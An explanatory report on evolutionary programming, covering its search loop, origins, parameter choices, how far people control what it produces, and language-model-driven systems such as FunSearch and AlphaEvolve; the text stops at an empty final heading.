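# Evolutionary programming as a route to AI, and how far people control what it produces

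## What is evolutionary programming, and how does a run work?

Evolutionary programming produces computer programs by repeated variation and selection. People write a test and supply the components from which programs can be built, rather than working out the solution and writing it themselves, as they would in ordinary software development. They then start a search, in which software generates many programs, scores each one on the test, keeps the better ones, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process.

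In *Genetic Algorithms*, a 1992 article for *Scientific American*, the computer scientist John Holland wrote that one of the greatest hurdles in software design is having to spell out beforehand every feature of a problem and every action a program should take. Evolution removes that hurdle. Holland also acknowledged that the search may return a working program whose structure no person fully understands. People who use the method choose the conditions of the search but not the program it returns, which raises the question of how far they control the result.

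The term "evolutionary programming" first referred to a method that the engineer Lawrence Fogel developed in the 1960s. Many specialists still use it only in this narrow sense and call the whole family "evolutionary computation". The broad sense is more useful for thinking about control because the same issues come up across the family.

### The loop

A candidate is one program, circuit or list of numbers in the search, and the population is all the candidates held at one time. The fitness function is the rule that gives each candidate its score. The evaluator is the software that runs a candidate and computes that score. With these in place, a run goes as follows:

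1. Initialise: the software fills the population with candidates, usually random ones.
2. Score: the evaluator runs every candidate and applies the fitness function.
3. Select: the software picks parents, giving candidates with better scores a better chance.
4. Vary: it makes new candidates from the parents, either by mutation (changing one parent at random) or by crossover (combining pieces of two parents).
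5. Replace: the new candidates take the place of some or all of the old ones, which completes one generation.
6. Stop: if a candidate is good enough, or the allotted number of generations has run out, the software returns the best candidate found so far. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

People do nearly all of their work before step 1. In *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, Koza and Poli list what people must supply: the variables, constants and operations that programs may use, the fitness function, settings such as the population size, and a rule for stopping. After that, people do not usually intervene, although someone may end the run early. The steps stay the same from one problem to the next. The loop is also recognisably the same in AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, although a language model carries out step 4.

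Chance affects a run at several points. The first candidates are random, and so are the places where mutation and crossover occur. Selection is also partly random, so the best candidate in a population may leave no offspring, and the worst may leave some. This can be useful because a poor candidate can contain a piece that becomes valuable when combined with pieces of other candidates.

### A run with numbers

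Koza and Poli work through a run small enough to follow by hand. The task is to find a formula that matches x²+x+1 for values of x between −1 and 1. The target is already known, so the example only shows the mechanics. Candidate formulas can use x, constants between −5 and 5, and the four operations of arithmetic. Dividing by zero returns 1 so that it can't crash the run.

The fitness function measures the area between the candidate's curve and the target's curve. A lower score is better, and zero is a perfect match. The run stops when a candidate scores below 0.01. The population is only four candidates, whereas real runs use thousands or millions.

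Each candidate program is written as a tree, with an operation at every branching point and a variable or constant at every tip. The tree for x²+1, for example, has a plus sign at the top, with a 1 below it on one side and a multiplication sign joining two x's on the other. This structure lets any branch replace any other, and the result will still run. By contrast, Holland noted that random changes to the text of a program in an ordinary language such as FORTRAN mostly fail to produce a working program.

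The four random candidates in the first population score as follows.

| Candidate | Target minus candidate | Area between the curves |
|---|---|---|
| x+1 | x² | 0.67 |
| x²+1 | x | 1.00 |
| 2 | x²+x−1 | 1.70 |
| x | x²+1 | 2.67 |

The first row is easy to check, since the area under x² from −1 to 1 is two thirds. (For the constant 2, Koza and Poli print 1.67, but the integral comes to 1.70.) None of the four is a good answer, and even the least bad, the straight line x+1, has the wrong shape.

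The software now builds the next generation. It copies x+1 unchanged. It then happens to pick the constant 2, only the third best of the four, for mutation. The mutation replaces the 2 with a randomly grown branch, x divided by x. That equals 1, so the candidate's score improves from 1.70 to 1.00.

Crossover then produces the target from the two best candidates, x+1 and x²+1. Replacing the 1 in x²+1 with the whole of x+1 gives x²+(x+1), which matches the target exactly and scores zero. In Koza and Poli's version, x+1 instead replaces one of the two x's in x·x, giving x·(x+1)+1, which multiplies out to the same formula.

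Either way, the success takes some luck. In their plainest form, x+1 has three points where crossover can cut (the plus sign, the x and the 1) and x·x+1 has five, so there are fifteen ways to move a piece of the first into the second. Three of them give the exact answer, by replacing the 1 or either x with the whole of x+1. Of the other twelve, four produce x+1 again, three reproduce x²+1, and the rest give x+2, x²+x, x, 1 and 2. None of the twelve scores better than the 0.67 that x+1 already had.

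If all fifteen grafts are equally likely, the chance of success is one in five. Small choices by the people who set up the run can change that figure a lot. Under a common rule that Koza and Poli describe, the software cuts at an operation 90 per cent of the time and at any point the other 10 per cent. All three successful grafts replace a variable or a constant, so this rule lowers the chance to about one in eighteen. Both figures assume that selection has already paired the right two parents. Koza and Poli acknowledge that real runs very rarely finish after one generation.

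The software compared areas and cut and pasted branches, without doing any algebra on the target. The x² came from one parent and the x+1 from the other, and they ended up together because the programs containing them had scored well enough to become parents.

### Where the methods came from

Fogel aimed to create artificial intelligence from the start. In *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965) argued that purposeful behaviour depends on an ability to predict one's environment, and they set out to evolve machines that could predict theirs. The American Society for Cybernetics contrasts Fogel's proposal to simulate evolution with the more traditional AI research of the time, which modelled human biological and psychological processes.

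Fogel evolved finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a small number of states. When it receives a symbol, a table determines which symbol it emits and which state it moves to. *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*, by Fogel, Angeline and Fogel, describes five ways to mutate a machine: add a state, delete a state, change the starting state, change an output symbol, or change where a transition leads. Fogel's method did not use crossover.

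Lecture slides on Fogel's 1966 book, *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*, describe a typical experiment. The environment was the string 101110011101, repeated, and the run began with identical five-state machines. Three parents produced one mutated offspring each. The software scored all six on how well they predicted the string so far, and the best three survived. After every five rounds, the best machine predicted the next symbol. In one of the early experiments, perfect predictors appeared after 19 symbols.

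The 1965 paper reports a harder test, in which the symbols came from an unknown machine driven by random noise. Guessing at random among the four possible symbols would be right a quarter of the time. Over 160 predictions, the evolved machines were right 51.5 per cent of the time. When Fogel's team also gave them the noise that was driving the unknown machine, the figure rose to 80 per cent. When the team gave them an irrelevant signal instead, it fell to 40.5 per cent, because some of the search went into looking for information that was not there.

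Some of these experiments showed how much the results depended on the scoring. A machine with enough states can match the record by storing it, so Fogel's team deducted a little from the score for each state. In another experiment, the string marked the prime numbers, with a 1 for each prime and a 0 for every other number. Machines with very few states came to score well, since primes become rarer as numbers grow and "not prime" becomes a safe answer. The team then lengthened the stretch of string that the machines saw and gave extra credit for predicting the rarer symbol. The machines soon learned to rule out multiples of 2 and 3.

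Even simple problems took many trials. In a later experiment on the same twelve-symbol string, Fogel and Fogel obtained a perfect eight-state predictor at the 63rd prediction (*Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming*, 1986). The software evaluated 12,603 offspring over the full run of 196 predictions.

Other researchers developed similar ideas independently, and their methods differ mainly in what evolves and how it varies. In genetic algorithms, which Holland developed from the mid-1960s, each candidate is a string of 1s and 0s that represents a design or a strategy. Most variation comes from crossover, which lines up two strings and swaps everything on one side of a random point. Mutation plays a smaller role, flipping roughly one symbol in 10,000.

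Evolution strategies began with students at the Technical University of Berlin, who wanted to improve physical objects such as shapes in a wind tunnel. In an evolution strategy, a candidate is a list of numbers. Beyer and Schwefel (2002) give the two original rules in *Evolution strategies*. The first is to change all the numbers at once, at random and mostly by small amounts. The second is to keep the new list unless it performs worse than the old one.

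Genetic programming, which John Koza championed from the late 1980s, evolves executable programs, traditionally as trees like those above. Crossover typically produces about 90 per cent of each new generation, and mutation only about 1 per cent.

These labels matter less than they once did. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, report that the older schools worked in isolation until the early 1990s. By the time of their survey, they had borrowed so much from each other that the schools' traditional names could be misleading.

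### Gradient descent, the main alternative

Developers train today's neural networks mainly by a different procedure, gradient descent. A neural network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means finding good values for them. In the polynomial example, suppose that the form x²+wx+1 is fixed and only the weight w is unknown. The error can be defined as the square of the gap between this formula and the target, added up over the interval, which is ⅔(w−1)². If w starts at 0, the slope of the error there is −4/3, so raising w will reduce the error. Gradient descent therefore raises w by a fixed fraction of the slope's size. With a fraction of 0.3, w goes from 0 to 0.4, then to 0.64, then to 0.78, and so on towards the correct value of 1. The same principle applies to a large network with billions of weights. The software computes how each weight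 affects the error, then adjusts them all together.

Gradient descent gets much more information from each trial than evolution does, because a gradient shows which way to move every weight, while a fitness score shows only how good a candidate was. But gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly as the weights change. A plus sign can't change smoothly into a multiplication sign, so there is no slope to follow from one program tree to another. Evolution needs only a score, so it can work on source code, circuits and physical objects.

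It can also work when slopes exist but are hard to measure. In the founding experiment of June 1964, the Berlin students adjusted a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. According to Beyer and Schwefel, the random rule did better than both a strategy that followed estimated gradients and one that changed a single variable at a time.

When people evolve a program or train a neural network, they choose the measure of success and the general form of the answer, but nobody writes the result by hand. A complaint that nobody designed an evolved program would also apply to the weights of a trained neural network.

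### What it means to control the result

In this report, people's control over a search and its product means how far they can specify what they want, predict what will result, understand it, and correct or stop it.

Specifying means putting what people want into a form the search can use, above all the fitness function. This was trivial in the polynomial run because the target was a known formula. Usually people have only a test, and a wrong program can pass it. Holland remarked that poor sorting programs are easy to weed out by checking that each number in the output is larger than the one before, but a program that ignores its input and always prints 1, 2, 3 would pass that check.

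Before the polynomial run starts, we know that every candidate will be a valid program built from the permitted ingredients, but not which program will win. A second run might end with a different tree for the same formula, or with a formula that only approximates the target, since any score below 0.01 ends the search. An approximate formula would stay close to the target between −1 and 1, but nothing in the run would constrain its output at x = 10.

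Understanding an evolved program means being able to say how it works, which is not easy. Even Koza and Poli's tiny example produced x+1−0 in place of x+1, and x divided by x, plus 0, in place of the constant 1. Such clutter doesn't hurt a candidate's score unless the score counts length. A reader can remove it from a tree with five points, but removing it from one with thousands is much harder.

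People can stop a run at any moment, but correcting what it produces is harder. They can alter the fitness function and run the search again, as Fogel's team did with the prime numbers, or edit the winning program directly, which is safe only if they understand it.

People can direct an evolutionary run without understanding what it produces. Some years after the wind-tunnel experiment, the Berlin group evolved a nozzle for hot water that flashes into steam inside it. The group could measure what it wanted and could have halted the work at any stage, and the nozzle performed unexpectedly well. But Beyer and Schwefel recall that its shape was so strange that it took a while for anyone to understand the physics behind it.

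## What must people choose before a run starts?

Koza and Poli separate the choices that define the problem from those they call "administrative", such as the population size and the stopping rule.

This distinction matters for control because the ingredients and the fitness function determine which programs the search can produce and which of them count as good, while the administrative settings mostly affect how fast it finds a good one. The boundary isn't sharp, because a stopping rule usually includes a test of success, and a search that is too slow will use up its budget and end with a poor answer.

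### Representation and building blocks

The representation limits what a search can find. If people had left multiplication and division out of the polynomial run described earlier, every candidate would have been a straight line. The area between the target and the best line, x+1.25, is 0.50, so no population size or number of generations could have produced the score below 0.01 that ended the run.

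Allowing too many ingredients causes a different problem by enlarging the search. With four operations and two kinds of tip (x and a constant), there are 256 trees with two operations and three tips, the size of x·x+1. With 20 operations and ten kinds of tip, there are 800,000. Most of the extra trees are useless for this target, but the software has to score them to rule them out.

Many tasks need specialised ingredients. Koza and Poli explain that for a robot to mop a floor, people must tell the software what the robot can do, such as move, turn and swish the mop. People may also fix how many subroutines a program has, restrict which pieces can fit together, or leave the structure to the search. Users of Koza's Genetic Programming Problem Solver don't have to choose ingredients, because its designers chose the four operations of arithmetic and a conditional for every problem.

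### Fitness function and test cases

A fitness function usually relies on a sample of test cases. In the polynomial run the score was an area, but in practice software estimates such an area from dozens or hundreds of values of x. If people used only −1, 0 and 1, the formula x³+x²+1 would get a perfect score because it matches the target at all three values, although at x = 0.5 it gives 1.375 instead of 1.75. More test cases make such accidental matches less likely, but scoring each candidate then takes more computation. A population of 1,000 that runs for 50 generations on 100 test cases needs five million program executions.

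People also choose how finely to grade candidates. If the task is to set 100 bits to 1 and only the complete answer earns credit, every other candidate scores the same. Selection then can't favor candidates that are closer to the answer, and the search amounts to guessing one string out of about 10³⁰. Partial credit guides the search, but it also lets candidates collect points without doing the job.

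Most practical fitness functions combine several aims, so people have to decide how much each aim counts. *Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Eiben, Hinterding and Michalewicz, 1999) describes a common method for problems with constraints, which adds a penalty, multiplied by a weight W, to the score. For example, a search for short delivery routes might add W kilometres to a route's score for each kilogram over the van's limit. If W is 0.01, an overload of 500 kilograms adds only 5 kilometres, so an illegal route that saves 6 kilometres beats the legal one. If W is enormous, a nearly perfect route that is one kilogram over the limit loses to a very bad legal route, and its good features may disappear from the population. Choosing W is therefore part of deciding what counts as success.

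### Population size

Koza and Poli call population size the most important of the administrative settings. If the total number of evaluations is fixed, a larger population means fewer generations. For example, 100,000 evaluations allow 1,000 candidates over 100 generations or 100 candidates over 1,000 generations.

Theorists often study such trade-offs on a deliberately easy problem, in which a candidate is a string of n bits and its score is the number of 1s. Suppose that one parent produces several children in each generation, and the best child always replaces it. If each bit flips with probability 1/n, about 63 per cent of the children differ from their parent, and late in the search nearly all of those are worse. With five children, all five are worse in about one generation in ten, and the score falls. With 20 children, this happens in about one generation in 10,000.

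If there are too few children, slipping makes the expected time grow exponentially with n, the number of bits. Rowe and Sudholt found that the number of children needed to avoid this grows with the logarithm of n, according to *Runtime Analysis for Self-adaptive Mutation Rates* (2018). For 100 bits, that number is about ten.

If the parent survives until a child at least equals it, the search can't lose progress, and producing many children is wasteful. *Towards a Theory-Guided Benchmarking Suite for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) reports that one child per generation uses the fewest evaluations on this problem. Extra children help only if people have enough computers to score them at the same time, and even then with diminishing returns. *The (1+λ) Evolutionary Algorithm with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rate* (2017) recounts a proof that the number of generations falls in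 proportion to the number of children only while that number is small, on the order of log n or slightly more.

A single line of descent is enough for this problem because each bit can be corrected independently of the others. On harder problems, a larger population can hold several partial solutions for crossover to combine, so these results don't mean that small populations are best in general.

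### Mutation and crossover rates

The mutation rate has the best-understood effect of any setting. The simplest evolutionary algorithm, called the (1+1) EA, starts from a random string of n bits. It makes one child by flipping each bit independently with probability c/n, so that c bits flip on average, and keeps the child unless it is worse than the parent.

The expected time to set all n bits to 1 is roughly (e^c/c)·n·ln n evaluations. When k bits are still wrong, a child has about a k·c/n chance of correcting one of them and about an e^(−c) chance of leaving everything else alone. A child that does both therefore takes about (e^c/c)·n/k evaluations to appear, and adding up these waits as k falls to 1 gives the total.

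Witt (2011), in *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA*, proved that this is the right leading term for every linear fitness function when c is constant and n is large. In a linear function, each bit contributes its own fixed amount to the score. The formula is smallest at c = 1, so the best rate for large n is one expected flip per child. The table gives figures for 100 bits.

| Average flips per child (c) | Evaluations by the formula | Children identical to the parent | Average wait to correct the last wrong bit |
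|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,100 | 90% | 1,100 |
| 1 | 1,250 | 37% | 270 |
| 5 | 13,700 | 0.6% | 3,200 |

At the low mutation rate, most of the children the algorithm evaluates are exact copies of their parents. At the high rate, nearly every child that corrects the last wrong bit also makes some of the other 99 wrong.

The formula omits smaller terms that still matter at 100 bits. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (Hwang and Witt, 2019) gives a more precise expression, which comes to about 1,070 evaluations for c = 1 instead of 1,250. For c = 5 the formula overestimates by more, and the true average is nearer 7,000. A fivefold error in the mutation rate therefore makes this search about seven times slower, which is inconvenient but manageable.

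On other problems, the same kind of error does serious harm. Lengler (2018), in *A General Dichotomy of Evolutionary Algorithms on Monotone Functions*, studied problems in which changing any 0 to a 1 always improves the score, but a small group of bits counts for much more than the rest, and that group changes over time. When many bits flip at once, a child that gains one important bit wins even if it has lost several unimportant ones. These losses add up as different bits become important.

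The (1+1) EA solves every problem of this type quickly when c is below 1, but needs exponential time on some of them when c is above about 2.13. In Lengler's simulations with 10,000 bits, the algorithm had 99 per cent of the bits right after 100,000 rounds when c was 0.9. When c was 4, it had 85 per cent right, and it had not improved after 500,000 rounds. On a linear function, raising c from 1 to 4 would only have made the search about five times slower.

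Adding a fixed number of parents or children did not change Lengler's threshold, but adding crossover did. With crossover and a large enough population, the search works with any fixed mutation rate on the problems he constructed. Without crossover, the search can never combine useful pieces that arise in different candidates. Crossover alone, however, can only rearrange what the population already contains. If every candidate has a 0 in the same position, lining up two strings and swapping their ends will never produce a 1 there.

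### Selection method

Tournament selection is a common way to choose parents. The software draws s candidates at random, and the best of them becomes a parent. A larger s means stronger selection pressure.

Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated how fast the best candidate would take over a population under selection alone, without mutation or crossover. They start with one copy of the best candidate in a population of N, so the others have a share of 1−1/N. A tournament of s candidates selects one of the others only if it includes no copy of the best, so their share is raised to the power s each generation. After t generations it is (1−1/N) to the power sᵗ. Takeover, defined as the point when only one other candidate remains, takes approximately (ln N + ln ln N)/ln s generations.

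For a population of 1,000, the formula gives about 13 generations when s = 2 and fewer than 5 when s = 7. With s = 2, copies of the best candidate make up 64 per cent of the population after ten generations. Even with a million candidates, takeover at s = 2 needs only about 24 generations.

Fast takeover is dangerous because the best candidate early in a run is usually still poor. Once its copies fill the population, crossover has nothing new to combine, and further progress depends mainly on mutation. Specialists call this premature convergence. Goldberg and Deb suggest that this is why Genitor, a system with very strong selection, needed large or multiple populations.

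Selection can also be too weak. Some methods choose parents with probability proportional to their raw scores. If the scores of 1,000 candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Goldberg and Deb's formula for this kind of selection gives a takeover time of about 6,900 generations. Takeover is slow because the top candidates have nearly equal scores, so the best has almost no advantage over those just below it.

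The takeover formula describes averages, and an individual run can depart from them from the first generation. With s = 2, a population of 1,000 and random draws that allow repeats, there is a 14 per cent chance that no tournament in the first generation includes the single best candidate, which then leaves no descendants. With s = 7 the chance is about 0.1 per cent. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) call this kind of accident part of selection noise in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*. Many programmers guard against it by always copying the best candidate into the next generation.

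Selection pressure also has to match the amount of variation. With s = 2, a rare good candidate gets two offspring per generation on average. If mutation and crossover spoil more than half of them, the candidate will tend to die out even though it is the best. With s = 7, it can survive the loss of up to six offspring in seven. People who raise the mutation rate may therefore have to strengthen selection as well, which is one reason they can't choose settings independently.

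### Starting candidates, budget and stopping rule

People set a maximum size for the random trees that start a run of genetic programming. Crossover produces little that is new if the starting candidates are too alike. Varied random candidates avoid this problem, but nearly all of them will be very poor, and on a hard problem they may all score zero.

Adding an existing human solution to the first population can save a lot of time, but it also narrows the search. If that solution scores far above its random competitors, the takeover calculation applies, and its copies may replace everything else within a few generations. A good start also can't make up for a bad mutation rate. On Lengler's hard problems, a search with too high a rate needs exponential time even if it starts with only a small fraction of the bits wrong.

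A stopping rule can be too lenient or too strict. In the polynomial run, a threshold of 0.7 would have ended the search at the straight line x+1, which appeared in the first random population. With a threshold of zero, no approximation would have been close enough, and the run would have continued until its allotted generations ran out. That allotment is a guess about how long the search needs. On the 100-bit problem with the best-known rate, the average is about 1,070 evaluations, so a budget of 1,000 would cut off many runs shortly before they succeeded. A much larger budget can be wasted on a population that has already converged, in which case several shorter runs from different starting populations may be a better use of the evaluations.

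### Tuning before a run and adapting during it

Eiben and colleagues distinguish tuning, which means finding good parameter values before the run and then leaving them fixed, from parameter control, which means changing them during the run.

Tuning is laborious because the settings interact. Five settings with five possible values each give 3,125 combinations. Since chance affects every run, people might want ten runs of each combination, or 31,250 runs. In practice they often adjust one setting at a time and miss values that work well together. Even a perfectly tuned mutation size may not suit a whole run, because large mutations may be useful early and small ones near the end.

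Eiben and colleagues illustrate the alternatives with the mutation step, the typical size of a random change to a list of numbers. Under deterministic control, the step follows a schedule, for example shrinking steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the run. People know its value at every generation in advance, but the schedule does not change in response to how the search is going.

Adaptive control uses feedback to adjust the step size. A well-known rule by Ingo Rechenberg, a pioneer of evolution strategies, enlarges the step when more than a fifth of mutations are improvements and shrinks it when fewer are. Under self-adaptive control, each candidate carries its own step size, which mutates along with the rest of it. Candidates with suitable step sizes tend to have better offspring, so those step sizes spread without an explicit rule.

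Self-adaptation works for the mutation step because the step has no direct effect on a candidate's score. But if each candidate carried its own penalty weight W, a candidate that broke the constraints could improve its score by lowering W, without finding a better solution. Eiben and colleagues say this would allow evolution to "cheat". People can safely let a search adjust how it varies its candidates, but they give up part of their control over the goal if they also let candidates adjust their own scoring.

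More recent work has shown that adapting the settings during a run can improve performance. Doerr and Doerr (2018) survey mathematical proofs of this in *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization*. One algorithm that Lengler discusses takes about n·√(log n) time on the bit-setting problem with fixed settings, but only time proportional to n when the settings adapt.

In differential evolution, a popular method for evolving lists of numbers, designers commonly use feedback to adjust the two main variation settings, according to *Is Selection All You Need in Differential Evolution?* (2025). They usually put population size on a fixed schedule because it is hard to define success for a population size. The leading versions rarely use self-adaptation. *Toward Automated Algorithm Design* (2024) reviews a newer approach, in which developers train a separate policy on many problems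 and then let it adjust the settings during each run.

People still have to make choices, because the adapting mechanism has settings too. *Selection Hyper-heuristics Can Automatically Adjust the Learning Period* (2026) cites a case in which tuning the settings of a self-adjusting mechanism improved performance by about 15 per cent. A plausible rule, such as raising the mutation rate whenever progress stalls, can also backfire. Lengler warns that progress always stalls near the optimum, where a high rate does the most damage. *Review of Parameter Tuning Methods for Nature-Inspired Algorithms* (2023) describes both tuning and control as open problems.

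### Why no setting is best for every problem

Researchers once hoped to find standard values that would work on almost any problem. Eiben and colleagues report two well-known attempts. Kenneth De Jong experimented with a set of numerical test problems. John Grefenstette used one genetic algorithm to search for the best settings of another, and got different answers for the two measures of performance he optimised.

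| Recommendation | Population size | Crossover rate | Mutation rate per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Jong | 50 | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| Grefenstette, "on-line" performance | 30 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Grefenstette, "off-line" performance | 80 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

The recommended mutation rates differ tenfold, and the recommended crossover rates differ more than twofold. Eiben and colleagues conclude that any search for generally optimal settings is "lost a priori".

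The mathematical reason is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that all search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, provided that they never score the same candidate twice.

To see why, suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1. That makes eight possible problems. If A scores 0, four problems remain. B and C each score 1 in two of them, so no rule for choosing the next candidate can do better than any other. The same reasoning applies to longer searches and to any choice of settings, so a setting that helps on some problems must hurt on others by the same total amount.

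The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including the vast majority in which scores follow no pattern. But real problems usually have some structure, such as similar candidates having similar scores, and within a structured class one setting can be best, as Witt proved for linear functions. People who choose settings are therefore guessing what kind of problem they have. Lengler's results show how much a wrong guess can matter, since a rate of c = 4 slows the search somewhat on linear functions and prevents success on some of the functions he studied.

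### How much human knowledge a setup carries

Koza argued that genetic programming could match human inventors and set out criteria for judging when it had. A result is "human-competitive" if it meets at least one of eight conditions, such as equalling a patented invention or competing well against people in a contest. Koza and Poli list 36 results that qualify. All eight conditions concern the quality of the result, not how much knowledge people built into the setup.

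Controllers are a good example. A controller keeps a machine at a desired state, for instance by holding a motor at a set speed. Koza's team evolved two controllers that outperformed experts' published designs, and one of the evolved controllers infringed an existing patent.

People supplied the principles of control engineering before the search began. Koza and Poli's list of ingredients for such problems includes integrators, which add up a signal over time, and differentiators, which measure how fast it is changing. Engineers had patented controllers built from such parts by the 1940s. The inputs include both the desired value and the machine's actual output, so the idea of feedback is there from the start. People also set the standard of success, because the team compared its controllers with the published designs on the experts' own criteria.

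These choices still left the design to the search. Koza and Poli note that a single set of electrical components can be used to evolve amplifiers, filters and many other circuits, and the parts of a controller are similarly general. People supplied the parts and the test, and the search determined which parts to use, how to connect them and what numerical values to give them. In one case it produced a design that an existing patent covered.

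## What changes when a language model writes the variations?

Koza's team had to list the parts a controller could contain before evolution could start combining them. When a language model writes the variations, people supply ordinary source code instead, and the model generates changes to it. A candidate can contain anything the programming language allows. The rest of the loop is largely unchanged.

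### Why random edits rarely improve source code

Lines of source code depend on each other. If a random edit renames a variable in the line that defines it, every later line that uses the old name fails. *Satori-SWE* (2025), which uses evolution to repair software, gives undefined variables as an example of damage from random changes.

Random edits don't always break a program, however. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and Fast (2012) studied 22 programs and found that more than 30 per cent of random mutations left the test results unchanged. According to *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019), those mutations copied, deleted or swapped whole pieces of a program's syntax tree, which is less likely to break it than changing individual characters. But an edit that leaves every test result unchanged doesn't raise the score either, and many improvements need several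 changes at once.

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly random mutation fails as more changes are needed at once. They took a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and introduced up to five bugs by misnaming each of the four variables and changing the two to a three. A single edit had to fix all the bugs. The chance of success fell exponentially as bugs were added, and with all five, none of 100,000 random mutations worked. If each correction had a one in 50 chance of appearing, for example, all five would appear together only about once in 300 million edits.

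A language model with 300 million weights, small even then, could fix all five bugs in one edit. It was trained on changes that programmers had saved on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with a short message describing its purpose, to predict the change from the file and the message. Lehman and colleagues could therefore request a mutation in plain words, for example by asking for a small change to a named function. Misnaming more variables hardly affected the model's success rate, but adding the fifth bug, which was of a different kind, lowered it.

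Not every language model is good at writing variations. In *Satori-SWE*, models trained only to write a repair from the problem description and the code struggled to improve an existing one.

### FunSearch

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used such edits to obtain new results on open mathematical problems. The best-known result from their system, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n. The lists that contain only 0s and 1s always form a cap set, so for eight digits it is easy to get one with 2⁸ = 256 lists.

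People wrote most of the program. It started with an empty collection and repeatedly added the highest-priority list that didn't break the rule. Only the function that assigned priorities could change, and at first it gave every list the same priority. To make a new candidate, the software put two earlier versions of this function in a prompt, ordered by score, followed by the heading of a third version. The language model then wrote the body of the third version. The software discarded programs that crashed, ran too long or gave invalid answers, and stored the others with their scores.

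FunSearch guarded against premature convergence by dividing the population into separate "islands". Every four hours, the software emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each one with the best program from a surviving island.

The search found a cap set of 512 for eight digits, larger than any known before. It took on the order of a million samples from the language model, and only four of 140 runs reached 512.

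Researchers could also read the evolved programs and learn from them. In related work on how fast cap sets can grow as n increases, FunSearch raised the best lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the winning program treated the digits symmetrically, in four groups of three. They restricted the next searches to symmetric solutions, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the true value remains very uncertain. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute the programs' readability partly to a selection rule that favoured short programs and partly to the language model, which had learned from code written by people. Traditional genetic programming doesn't tend to produce code that looks human-written.

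FunSearch also improved on practical rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. In tests with 100,000 items, the standard "best fit" rule used 3.79 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the evolved rule used 0.03 per cent more. Best fit always puts an item in the fullest bin that has room. The evolved rule does this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise leaves a larger space that a later item can fill.

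### AlphaEvolve, step by step

FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to about 20 lines, using millions of model samples. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language and typically needs thousands of samples. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind white paper.

People first supply a complete program, which can be crude, and put markers around the regions that may change. The code outside the markers stays fixed. They also write an evaluator that returns one or more scores, and they can add background text such as equations or research papers. The system then repeats these steps:

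1. Sample: the software draws a parent program from an archive, along with other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. Prompt: it combines these programs and their scores with the background text and instructions.
3. Edit: a language model returns passages of code to find and passages to replace them with.
4. Test: the software applies the edit and runs the new program on tests of increasing difficulty, dropping weak candidates early.
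5. Store: it adds the program and its scores to the archive.

Many of these cycles run at once, so there are no distinct generations. The original system used two models, a fast one for many suggestions and a more capable one for occasional better ones.

A single edit can make several related changes. In an example from the white paper, the program being improved trains an image classifier. The language model writes that the network has only three blocks, adds three more, and changes the training method to prevent the larger network from overfitting. It explains its changes in plain English, which helps people follow the search, but the evaluator scores only the code.

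### Which settings remain?

| Setting | With a language model |
|---|---|
| Fitness function and test cases | Remain, often with tests in stages |
| Starting candidates | Remain, but usually as one working program instead of many random ones |
| Population structure and selection pressure | Remain, as islands and rules for sampling parents |
| Budget | Remains, in model calls, tokens or dollars |
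| List of permitted operations | Disappears; the programming language and the marked regions set the limits |
| Mutation and crossover rates | Disappear; the model and the prompt determine how much changes |
| Choice of language models | New |
| Wording of the prompt, background text and number of earlier programs shown | New |

Selection pressure still has a numerical setting. FunSearch groups programs with identical scores on every input, and chooses a group with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a "temperature". A group that scores T points higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Lowering T strengthens selection, much as a larger tournament does.

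The size of a mutation is harder to set. Witt could prove how long a simple search would take because he knew the exact chance of every mutation, but a language model's edits don't follow such a simple rule. The length of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) point out in *ELMER* that a small code change can alter nearly everything a program does, while a larger rewrite can leave its behaviour the same. They trained a model to accept "low", "medium" or "high" as a mutation strength, and found that this input systematically changed the edits. This restores some of the control people had with a mutation rate.

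The language model's own tendencies can also narrow a search, even when the representation allows almost anything. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that in experiments on neural-network design, progress soon stalled when a model was simply asked to improve a configuration file. Giving the model less control over planning slowed the search at first but led to better designs later.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares a language model with a classical genetic algorithm in a search for quantum error-correcting codes. The genetic algorithm beat the language model by 47 per cent on a measure of how much information the codes could hold, and used 14,000 evaluations instead of 213,000. But that measure ignores how well a code resists errors. On a measure that includes error resistance, the genetic algorithm's codes at two sizes where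 the language model had failed reached at most a third of the language model's best score. After examining an earlier success, the language model also found a new structural strategy that the usual random edits to a syntax tree could not have produced.

### What AlphaEvolve has achieved

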